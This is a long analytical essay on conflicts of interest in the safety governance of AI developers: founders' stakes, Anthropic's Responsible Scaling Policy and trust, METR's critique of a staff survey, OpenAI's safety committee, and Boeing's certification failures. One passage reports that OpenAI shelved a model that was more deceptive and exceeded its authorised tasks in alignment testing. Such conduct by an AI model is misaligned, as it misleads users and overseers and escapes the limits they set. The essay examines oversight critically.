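Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), published in October, states that the company's seven co-founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a trust of "financially disinterested" people can choose most of the directors. It also warns that Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Such companies can skip some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors, but independent directors still have to review related-party transactions.

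The largest ties the press has reported from Anthropic's prospectus are with other companies. Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have invested billions in Anthropic, sell it computing power, distribute its models and compete with it. Anthropic acknowledged that its dependence on a few partners "could give rise to conflicts of interest", according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

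NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO* reports that Amazon can own at most 12% of the company and has no votes, board seat or board observer. These limits make it harder for Amazon to direct Anthropic through its shares, but do little to limit its power as a supplier. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon, $114.5 billion with Google and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft*.

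OpenAI may depend on related companies to a similar extent. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article that relies on a report by The Information, states that 45% of OpenAI's first-quarter spending went to related parties. Much of that money went to Microsoft, an investor that also supplies computing power. These figures come from the confidential draft, so the public can't check them as it can Anthropic's.

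Musk has often been on both sides of a deal at xAI, his own AI company. In 2025 xAI bought the social network X, which Musk also controlled, and SpaceX, his rocket company, has since bought xAI. In each deal, overpaying would have hurt the buyer's other shareholders, and underpaying would have hurt the seller's. Altman can at least leave a decision about Helion to directors he doesn't control, but when one person controls both companies, the directors on both sides may owe him their seats.

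Under Delaware's rules, if a company uses a committee to approve a deal with its controlling shareholder, the committee must have the power to negotiate and reject the deal. But SpaceX moved its legal home to Texas in 2024, so those rules don't apply to it. Now that xAI belongs to SpaceX, transfers of money or chips between the two are also internal, and there may be no related-party transaction to disclose.

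Musk's lawsuit also revealed a tie that a list of investments would miss. Shivon Zilis, an executive at his companies and the mother of four of his children, used to be a director of OpenAI. Testimony showed that she had kept Musk informed about OpenAI after he left, and that their relationship went back further than the public had known. Fan and Nguyen, who examine Musk's conflicts along with the structures of OpenAI and Anthropic, propose legally requiring AI start-ups to have a board safety committee. That could help, but the committee would need to know about its members' relationships as well as their shares.

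### From business deals to safety judgements

None of the deals in the court exhibit was a decision about model safety. If OpenAI overpaid Helion for electricity, it would lose money, but ChatGPT would be no more dangerous. Likewise, the Reddit contract is very little help in judging whether a particular release was reckless. OpenAI also has a separate Safety and Security Committee.

Outside investments matter more when a developer decides how fast to grow. According to GeekWire, Altman testified that "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI goes into securing energy and computing power. For years he did this while chairing an energy company. Energy and chip suppliers gain when AI developers build more data centres, so their shareholders have a reason to prefer expansion to a pause. If a decision to slow down cut Helion's value by 5%, Altman's stake would lose $85 million. But Helion has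 no revenue yet, and its value depends far more on whether fusion works than on when OpenAI releases its next model. His financial interest is therefore weak in any single release but stronger in decisions about OpenAI's growth over many years.

Section 144 doesn't stop a power contract from tying the chief executive's wealth more closely to the growth of AI, even if the board properly approves it at a fair price. Anthropic faces a similar pressure as a company. Its minimum commitments to the three cloud companies come to about $269 billion, and they don't shrink if it holds back a model for safety reasons. Recusal can't solve this, because the commitments affect everyone who works there.

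Conflicts of interest over business deals can also show whether executives tell their board the truth. Directors depend on the chief executive for much of what they know about both his investments and the company's safety tests. The former OpenAI directors' complaint about Altman's candour is therefore relevant to safety, though it doesn't show that he misled them about any test. In an earlier letter to Altman, the Democratic legislators Warren and Trahan asked about both OpenAI's protections for whistleblowers and its safeguards against conflicts of interest. They had good reason to ask about both, because employees who are afraid to criticise the chief executive's investments may also be afraid to object to a release date.

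A board could partly address the problem by extending OpenAI's 2019 rule to outside holdings. A director with a large stake in a supplier would sit out any vote in which faster growth might conflict with safety. For Altman, this could mean missing some of the board's most important votes. He could still present the company's case and answer questions, but the other directors would need their own source of information about the risks.

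## Developers assessing the safety of their own models

A developer's board has to rely mostly on the company's own staff to learn how dangerous a new model is, and many of those staff own shares in the company. Joan's panel could send her out of the room because it had four other members, but a developer can't exclude its conflicted staff in the same way, because nearly everyone who knows the model well enough to judge it has a similar conflict.

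### From the tests to the release

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company's own experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Colleagues and usually some trusted outsiders comment on the draft. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the responsible scaling officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what Anthropic may develop or release. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust afterwards. The board and the trust have to approve the report only if Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models.

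Employees who disagree can say so in the internal feedback, which goes to the board and the trust with the report. This rule is useful because it prevents the two deciders from withholding objections. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report. Until July, everyone with ordinary clearance saw it, but Anthropic narrowed the group because it was growing and some of the information was very sensitive.

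The officer interprets the policy, proposes changes to it with the chief executive, approves releases under it, oversees how the company carries it out, and receives complaints of violations. Accountants would call much of this self-review. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the assessment of whether its models might act against their developers' intentions.

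Anthropic's policy has strict rules on conflicts of interest, but only for outside reviewers. Reviewers, their superiors and their organisations must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and neither reviewers nor their superiors can be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone who works there. The policy has no rule about the chief executive's or the officer's own shares, and no founder could meet the standard it sets for outside reviewers. Anthropic may deal with these shares elsewhere.

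These interests matter more now that the policy leaves more to judgement. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Since February 2026 Anthropic has promised to delay only in certain situations, such as when it is clearly ahead of its competitors and about to build a highly capable model. It argues that pausing alone could let the least careful companies set the pace. The people who decide whether Anthropic is far enough ahead to have to delay would lose money if it did.

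Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the testers' evidence and recommends what safeguards a model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model that reaches a specified level of dangerous capability can't go on general release until an internal governance body accepts the safety case, a written argument that the risk is acceptable. Neither framework had a rule about the decision-makers' own shares. This conflict of interest is probably milder at Google DeepMind, because its staff receive shares in Alphabet, which earns most of its money from advertising, so delaying one model affects their wealth less.

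### What a delay could cost

In 2024 Anthropic made Jared Kaplan, one of its seven co-founders, its responsible scaling officer. The amended prospectus lists 242,351,170 shares for him, including any options and share awards that count. Each founder planned to sell 3,378,378 shares when the company went public in November, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. That sale would leave Kaplan with 238,972,792 shares, worth about $19.8 billion at the offering price of $83 (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The other founders' holdings are within 2% of his, so the sums below would hardly change if one of them took over the post.

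If Kaplan refused to approve a new model and the share price fell by 5%, he would lose about $990 million on paper. The loss would be $1.3 billion at $111.50, the price at which trading opened according to Moran (2026), *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*. These figures may be overestimates, because he may have to pay to exercise any options. *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*, in International Business Times, also reports that Forbes valued Amodei's slightly larger stake at only $14.1 billion. Still, 5% of that is about $700 million.

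The founders have made non-binding pledges to give away 80% of their shares eventually. If Kaplan counted only the fifth he would keep, the 5% fall would cost him about $200 million. The causes he plans to support would lose the other $790 million. The pledge is good evidence that he isn't simply trying to get rich, but he still has every reason to want the shares to be worth more, because those causes would then receive more money.

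A safety disaster that destroyed the company would cost him his whole $19.8 billion stake, 20 times what he would lose from the 5% fall caused by a delay. This gives him a financial reason to be careful, but it is too weak. If a delay would certainly cost 5% of his stake and would remove the risk of losing all of it, he gains financially from delaying only if that risk is above 5%. With a 3% risk, his expected loss from releasing the model is about $600 million, less than the $990 million he would lose by waiting. Hardly anyone outside the company would accept a 3% chance of a disaster on that scale, and most of the victims would own no shares. Anthropic warned investors that the damages from a catastrophic incident could be too large to insure, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

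The 5% fall is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on how long the price stays down. If it recovers before Kaplan sells anything, the delay costs him nothing, and even a tiny risk of disaster is a reason to wait. The calculation shows his incentive but not how he responds to it, and he may care much more about the future of AI than about his twentieth billion.

Other people's losses may put more pressure on Kaplan than his own. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion at the offering price, so a 5% fall would cost its shareholders $75 billion, and they include many of the people he works with. An employee with 20,000 shares would lose $83,000 out of $1.66 million. That is much less than Kaplan would lose, but she may have been planning to buy a house with the money. Some staff also give shares away. Anthropic recorded $2.0 billion in charges for its donation matching programme in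 the third quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

### METR's review of the February report

The best direct comparison between a developer's judgement and that of an outsider involves Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026. Anthropic argued in the report that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. A model that could do researchers' jobs might speed up the development of AI or weapons so much that safeguards couldn't keep up. Opus 4.6 had done so well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work that the tests could no longer rule out its ability to do those jobs. Anthropic instead relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff.

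METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, judged in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that this evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had given METR unpublished material, including the survey questions, and several of METR's objections came from reading those questions.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, they would all have chosen "Unlikely", and the survey would have looked unanimously reassuring.

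Anthropic contacted the five people who had at first given a higher answer, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR worried that employees might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although it saw no sign of strong pressure here. Checking only the alarming answers is a problem even without pressure. If two of these five people and two of the 11 who chose the lowest answer had misunderstood the question, the follow-up would correct only the mistakes among the five. This closely resembles the double standard that Moore and Loewenstein describe.

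One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic had counted this person among those who thought the model fell short, because they were "clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say.

METR also objected to the wording. The survey was introduced to participants as one of the main inputs for ruling the higher danger level in or out, and the heading above the key question referred to capabilities that "we don't expect to see". METR doubted in any case that people could judge such things accurately. In an experiment it ran in 2025, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had sped up their work when the tools had slowed it down.

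One further objection to the argument itself was that a model could greatly speed up AI research without replacing the researchers, for example by running all the experiments while humans chose the direction. Another was that Anthropic had given no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for research in every other dangerous field, such as biology.

Despite all this, METR agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests of Opus 4.6 and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

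Anthropic's later changes don't clearly address METR's largest objections. METR expected Anthropic to explain that one participant had never directly answered and to add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. Based on these expected corrections, METR wrote a second version of its review that dropped one significant objection and one minor one, but it recommends reading the original. Both versions include the objections to the range of answers, the small sample and the argument about full automation. Anthropic had the right to veto the review, which raises questions about METR's independence, but allowed METR to publish it without redactions.

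The errors METR found in the survey mostly made the model look safer than the evidence justified. One would expect such errors from people with a financial interest in a reassuring answer, but that doesn't prove the interest caused them. A reviewer checking a safety claim naturally looks for errors that make the model seem too safe, and people who are short of time also write poor surveys. Anthropic's conclusion was also probably right. It would be stronger evidence if a developer's errors kept leaning the same way over many reports, or if people without shares wrote better surveys under the same deadlines, but nobody has made either comparison.

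### The dispute in November

In the autumn, METR looked at the same kind of risk again in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had concluded that the models it had in July had not crossed its early warning threshold. METR accepted that the risk of a catastrophe from these models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

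Outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind this disagreement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and would also show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risk. Both reasons may be sincere, but when secrecy serves both safety and profit, outsiders can't tell which one motivated it.

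The threshold is a matter of judgement. A developer crosses it, roughly, when AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. In July Anthropic changed the definition so that a developer would not cross the threshold if AI was speeding up research but other factors were slowing progress by as much. The change makes sense if the aim is to detect runaway acceleration, but the executives who propose such changes also judge whether the company has crossed the threshold.

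On 9 November Anthropic stated that its new model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other about where the company is heading. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was much more critical, because METR had just estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. But Anthropic's definition concerns progress, which does not necessarily speed up as much as research does.

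Anthropic went public nine days later, and it is hard to say which answer would have suited its shareholders. Crossing the threshold sounds dangerous and can require the company to arrange an outside review. But thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as a plan to win by automating AI research, and investors who believed in that plan might have welcomed the news. The company also risked lawsuits if it misled investors. Because Anthropic's financial interest could have pushed it either way, that interest is poor evidence that either answer was biased.

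### A model that OpenAI held back

A developer's own tests can also stop a release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety at OpenAI, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

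OpenAI gave up weeks of sales of its best model in a highly competitive market, which is evidence that people with shares in a developer don't always find a reason to release. Altman also said that the company had delayed its own share sale to address safety concerns, according to BusinessToday.

The case is limited as evidence, however. Customers don't want a model that deceives them or goes beyond its instructions, so releasing it could have been bad for business too. The tests measured how the model behaved, which leaves less room for interpretation than a forecast about automated research. Outsiders also seldom hear about releases that a company nearly cancelled, although they do hear about the cancelled ones. To learn whether a company's interests affect its decisions, they would need to see every model's test results, the standard the company set before each test, and what it did next.

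In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive writes that his company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. This may well be true, but it is the company's own account, and it would be more convincing if it also listed the occasions when safety and revenue conflicted and the company chose revenue.

### Boeing's certification staff

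Aircraft manufacturers have been checking their own products for much longer than AI developers have. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) doesn't have enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do much of the work on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 of these employees when it was developing the 737 MAX. Boeing paid them and, under an arrangement that began in 2009, also selected and managed them, so even those who owned no shares had divided loyalties.

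Boeing surveyed these employees in November 2016, while it was seeking approval for the MAX. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it, according to *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight control system called MCAS acted on false readings from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

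The committee found that years earlier a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the employees who acted for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the FAA. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX.

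The survey recorded what employees perceived, so it can't show that pressure caused any particular employee to stay silent. But Boeing had the results almost two years before the first crash. A developer could run the same survey among its safety testers every year at almost no cost and send the results straight to the board.

Congress reformed the system in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The FAA now approves the employees who act on its behalf, these employees can contact FAA staff directly, and managers who interfere with their work risk fines. When the FAA interviewed a small sample of them in 2021, about a third still described obstacles to their independence. Boeing has since placed them under separate managers. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress reported that this change had reduced the opportunities for interference,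 but that Boeing could still retaliate against them through salaries and the rankings it uses to decide whom to furlough.

Staff who test their own employer's AI models are in a weaker position than the Boeing employees who assessed its planes, even before the 737 MAX crashes. Those employees had a formal duty to a regulator, which could withdraw their authority or refuse to certify the plane. AI testers usually have only their employer's policy to rely on, and the employer can rewrite it.

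### Safeguards inside the company

A tester's pay or promotion should not depend on the manager who needs the model released. The Boeing panel's findings suggest that changing the reporting lines won't achieve this if the same executives still set salaries and choose whom to lay off. A developer could instead let a board committee decide the pay and dismissal of its senior safety staff.

Anthropic's policy separates the reporting lines for complaints fairly well. Staff can report a suspected breach anonymously to the responsible scaling officer or to at least one executive who does not work under him, and a complaint about the officer can go to a member of the board. The board gets a quarterly update on all such reports. However, the policy has no similar rule for complaints about the chief executive, who approves releases along with the officer.

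Anthropic also promises to protect from retaliation anyone who reports a breach, and not to use contracts to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In February it added a way to ask informally whether something might be a breach, according to Anthropic (2026). This should help, since an unsure employee may not want to start an investigation. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives such promises some legal backing by protecting employees who assess the most serious risks at large developers.

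All these channels are better suited to reporting broken rules than poor judgement. Anthropic's policy lets the chief executive and the officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If they follow the procedure but reach a conclusion that a tester thinks is reckless, she may have no breach to report. She needs a way to disagree without accusing anyone of misconduct. The company could let any tester attach to the Risk Report a signed dissent that managers can't edit, and publish the number of dissents even if it has to keep their contents secret.

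Most of METR's recommendations would also make it easier for employees to disagree. If a survey lets people enter any percentage, a worried employee can answer 30% without claiming that the danger is more likely than not. Neutral wording also helps. A developer could go further by having someone who did not write the report collect the answers, and by following up with either everyone or a random sample.

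Bonuses for safety staff should not depend on when a model is released or how well it sells. Shares are a harder problem because they are a large part of pay at AI companies, and a developer that offered only salaries would struggle to hire good testers. It could instead pay the cash value of the shares, at a price fixed before testing begins. It could also require staff to sell shares on dates set years in advance, so that a brief fall in the share price after a delay would rarely affect them. The second option is cheaper, but it does not address Kaplan's example, in which release was still the financially attractive choice despite a 3% risk.

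A founder with $19.8 billion in shares can't easily swap them for a salary, so it would be simpler to change who approves the release. Anthropic already requires two people to agree, but if both are founders, each has about $20 billion at stake. The company could give the second approval to someone who is paid in cash and whom the chief executive can't dismiss alone. That person would not lose $990 million by refusing, but would still depend on the company for a job and on its staff for information.

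## Trusts, safety committees and advisory councils

People who could refuse a release without losing money are easier to find outside a company than inside it. Anthropic has a trust, run by outsiders who own no shares in the company, that chooses part of its board. OpenAI has a committee of directors that can hold back a model. OpenAI and Google have also appointed councils of outside experts, but the companies could ignore their advice.

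| Body | Who appoints the members | What the members learn | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The sitting trustees, after consulting Anthropic | Regular briefings, risk reports, notice of some major decisions | Nothing directly, but they elect directors |
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Management's briefings on safety tests | Any model release |
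| DeepMind Health's reviewers, 2016–2018 | DeepMind | DeepMind's answers and their own audits | Nothing, but they published reports |
| Google's ethics council, 2019 | Google | Nothing, because it never met | Nothing |
| OpenAI's well-being council | OpenAI | What OpenAI brings to them | Nothing |

### Anthropic's trust

Shareholders normally elect a company's directors and can remove or sue them, and companies often pay directors in shares. Anthropic's 2023 announcement, *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, argues that this pushes directors to put shareholders first, even when a decision could harm people who have no dealings with the company. Anthropic therefore gave the trust a special class of stock that lets it elect directors but has no economic value. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by the trust's designers and published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance,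 describes it as a purpose trust, whose trustees serve an aim instead of named beneficiaries. Their aim, like Anthropic's, is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors, though Anthropic has said they consult the company first. The 2023 announcement names the trustees' employers and says they have no financial interest in Anthropic. It doesn't state their pay or whether they may own shares in Anthropic's rivals or suppliers.

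The trust was slow to use its power. One commenter in the online discussion *The Time article is materially wrong about a bunch of stuff* complains that the trustees took much longer than a few months to appoint their first director. Another thinks it is fine to spend a few months finding the right person. In April 2026 the trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to Anthropic's board, and Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees now made up a majority.

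The trust's majority lasted only a few weeks. Jay Kreps, one of its four directors, resigned in May. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong post, loops (2026) reports that the trust had still not replaced him in early October, about five months later, and presumes that he left because of a conflict of interest. The trust still had the right to a majority, but his departure left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. The chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict himself.

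### The seventh seat

Anthropic changed how its directors are chosen when it went public in November. The trust now elects three directors on its own and other shareholders elect three, according to La Nación's *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. The founders hold a voting majority, so they can decide who fills the shareholders' three seats. The trust nominates the seventh director but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

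The Standard (2026) explains that Anthropic is a controlled company because the trust elects most of its board. This status exempts Anthropic from leaving nominations to independent directors, and it has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. She is the chief executive's sister and, like the other founders, a major shareholder. As a committee member, she can help block one of the trust's choices.

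Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, says the changes "watered down" the trust's authority without fundamentally changing how the company is governed, according to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026). His assessment is fair as long as the founders and the trustees agree. If they disagree about whether to slow down, the deciding vote may fall to the seventh director, whom the founders will have had a say in choosing. Anthropic could fix this by giving up the exemption and leaving the seventh seat to the trust and the independent directors.

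Suppose the trustees hear that a model due out in two weeks may be dangerous. They can't forbid the release, and Anthropic has to tell them its decision only afterwards. An Anthropic spokesperson told TheWrap in 2023 that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee (*After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*). The board could, so the trustees would have to persuade it. Even if all three of the trust's own directors agreed with them, they would need a fourth vote. Replacing those three would still leave the trust with three votes, and it couldn't replace the seventh director without the committee's consent. The model would probably be released before the trustees had finished trying these options.

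The prospectus discloses most of these limits. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the prospectus states that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy. They influence the company through the directors they choose and the advice they give.

Others can also overrule the trust. The 2023 announcement described a "failsafe" under which a large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. thezvi concluded from the prospectus that the founders and employees can do this together. The employees vote with special shares that they receive almost entirely in proportion to the stock they have pledged to charity. Those with the most votes have therefore promised to give away much of their stock, but they still work for the company that the trust is supposed to check.

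The trust will become more powerful once enough founders have left, because their special voting share will then expire. thezvi expects this to happen well after the date by which Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If so, the trust will gain this power only after the most dangerous decisions have been made.

Investors don't seem to have worried much about the trust. Todd Underwood, a former engineering leader at Anthropic, told the New York Times (in an article also carried by The Irish Times) that many investment managers called him before the share sale but few asked about the company's unusual governance. More would presumably have asked if they had expected the trustees to give up large profits for safety.

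### Reviewers, briefings and the board's safety committee

In April 2026, version 3.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy gave the trust powers that bear more directly on safety. The trust can request an outside review of Anthropic's Risk Reports, and Anthropic selects the reviewers subject to the trust's approval. Anthropic must also brief the trustees regularly.

The right to request a review matters most when Anthropic would prefer not to have one. It gives the trustees a second opinion on the staff's account, and the company can't simply pick a reviewer it expects to be friendly. But Anthropic still proposes the candidates. If it proposed three firms that all hoped for more of its business, the trustees could reject them, but they would need to know the field well to see the problem. Letting the trustees propose their own reviewers would help. Timing is also a problem, because the company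 may release the model before the review of its report is finished.

Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee too. When the company filed its prospectus, the committee's members were Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Neither is an Anthropic executive, and the trust appears to have appointed both. However, the ban on owning shares applies to trustees, and Anthropic's description of the trust doesn't extend it to the directors they appoint.

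Committee members' main jobs need to be checked for conflicts of interest, as well as their shares. Narasimhan runs a drug company, and safeguards that stop a model from helping to make biological weapons can also hinder legitimate drug research, so he has a reason to want them looser. He also knows how a heavily regulated industry tests dangerous products, which is a good reason to have him on the committee. But if he recused himself from a decision about those safeguards, Liddell would be the only member left, so a committee that expects recusals needs at least four or five members.

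### Trustees' other interests

When Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, became a trustee in July 2026, Anthropic (2026) described the trustees as independent of its management and investors. Asianet Newsable's *Ben Bernanke Joins Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust* lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar among the others. Within weeks, Cuéllar had left the trust and joined the company. A ban on owning shares does not cover job offers, though Cuéllar's move doesn't show that the prospect of a job affected his work as a trustee. The trust could require trustees to declare any talks about a job as soon as they begin, and bar them from working for Anthropic for two years after they leave.

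Earlier trustees left because of duties elsewhere. Jason Matheny, who ran RAND, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with its policy work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, resigned before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024, according to *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Both were right to leave, since neither could have served two bodies with an interest in the same decisions. The trust lost two people who knew a lot about AI policy or safety.

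Charitable money is another tie that the ban doesn't cover. Anthropic has pledged at least 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, a stake that would be worth about $75 billion at the offering price, and its founders have made their own pledges on top of that. The trust's chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and another trustee, Richard Fontaine, runs a think tank on national security. Organisations like these depend on donors, and hardly any donor will have more to give than Anthropic's founders. Even if neither man asks for a grant, his colleagues might hope for one. A rule against grants to trustees' employers during each trustee's term and for a few years afterwards would deal with this.

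The trust has also become less expert in AI. Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined in October (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*), filling one of two vacancies (UA.News, *Astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs joins Anthropic trust*). The four trustees are now an astrophysicist, an economist, the head of a health charity and a specialist in national security. None is an AI safety researcher, although the prospectus lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields. thezvi calls the trust a body for good governance and not for AI safety. The trust may have less AI expertise partly because its trustees hold no shares, and many of the people who know the most about advanced models were paid partly in stock by the companies that build them.

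### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and made Sam Altman, the chief executive, a member. The committee's first task was to spend 90 days reviewing the company's safety processes, so he was helping to judge work he was responsible for. Altman left the committee that September. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair, and the other members were Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive. OpenAI said the committee could delay a release until its concerns were addressed.

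The committee's power became firmer in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised its business under terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The committee now belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors. The committee can require extra safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair sits on the Foundation's board and may attend the company's board meetings, but he is not a company director. When deciding safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.

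This gives the committee much more power over a single release than Anthropic's trust has, because the committee doesn't have to persuade a board or replace a director first. The duty to ignore profits is harder to assess. It would help a director who wanted to delay a release but feared a shareholder lawsuit. It may do less to reduce unconscious bias, since a reminder to be neutral didn't seem to help Spamann's law students.

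The committee is less separate from the business than its place in the Foundation suggests. Nearly every Foundation director also sits on the company's board, according to Fortune (2026). After the reorganisation, the Foundation held about 26% of the company, a stake then worth roughly $130 billion. A 5% fall in the company's value would have cost the Foundation $6.5 billion it could have spent on charitable work. The committee's members would not lose that money themselves, but they have a duty to the Foundation, which would. Anthropic's design is better on this point because the trust's share is worth the same whatever happens to the company.

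OpenAI has disclosed the jobs of its safety committee's members more readily than their investments. When Kolter joined the board in 2024, the company said that he advised Gray Swan, a start-up that tests the security of AI models. Within months, OpenAI was publishing results from Gray Swan's testing platform in its own safety reports. Readers could therefore see that the committee's chair had a tie to a firm whose evidence the committee might have to weigh. When OpenAI announced the new committee in September 2024, it gave D'Angelo's job but didn't mention his investment in the chip maker Cerebras.

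Christiano, one of the best-known researchers in AI alignment, joined the committee in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, then became a trustee at Anthropic and later a government official. A declaration form with a three-year look-back period would have covered his time on Anthropic's trust but not his job at OpenAI. People with such careers should have to declare any equity they kept from a past job at a developer, however long ago it ended.

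Outsiders know little about how the committee uses its power. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, because its proceedings are confidential. The committee could publish each year how many releases it had reviewed, delayed and stopped, and how often members had recused themselves, without revealing commercial secrets.

### Advisory councils

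In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, appointed a panel of nine public figures to review its health work with Britain's National Health Service. The members could commission their own audits, and they published their findings every year. In 2018 they pressed DeepMind to explain its relationship with Google and how it planned to make money from health care. That November DeepMind announced that the team behind its main health app would move to Google, and the panel was closed. Its members were unpaid and had criticised the company in public, but they couldn't prevent the closure.

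Google announced an eight-member ethics council in March 2019 and dissolved it nine days later, before its first meeting. More than 2,000 employees had signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, mainly because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member had resigned. Perhaps no choice of members would have satisfied everyone, but a council has little chance of restraining a company that can abolish it so easily.

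OpenAI appointed a council of eight experts on well-being and AI in October 2025, and said the company would remain responsible for its own decisions. The Wall Street Journal later reported that the council had unanimously opposed a plan to let adults have erotic conversations with ChatGPT, and that OpenAI had continued with it. The company shelved the plan in March 2026, after other people had also objected. The council may have contributed to that decision, but the public learned of its advice only through the press. If OpenAI had released the feature, users might have assumed that its well-being experts approved.

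A group of mathematicians formed in September 2026 has a better arrangement. The group, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, advises on AI companies' work in mathematics. Its members are unpaid and plan to publish their advice, so a company could ignore it but not hide it. They have interests of their own, since AI that proves theorems could make their skills less valuable, but readers of the advice can take that into account.

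### Independence without shares

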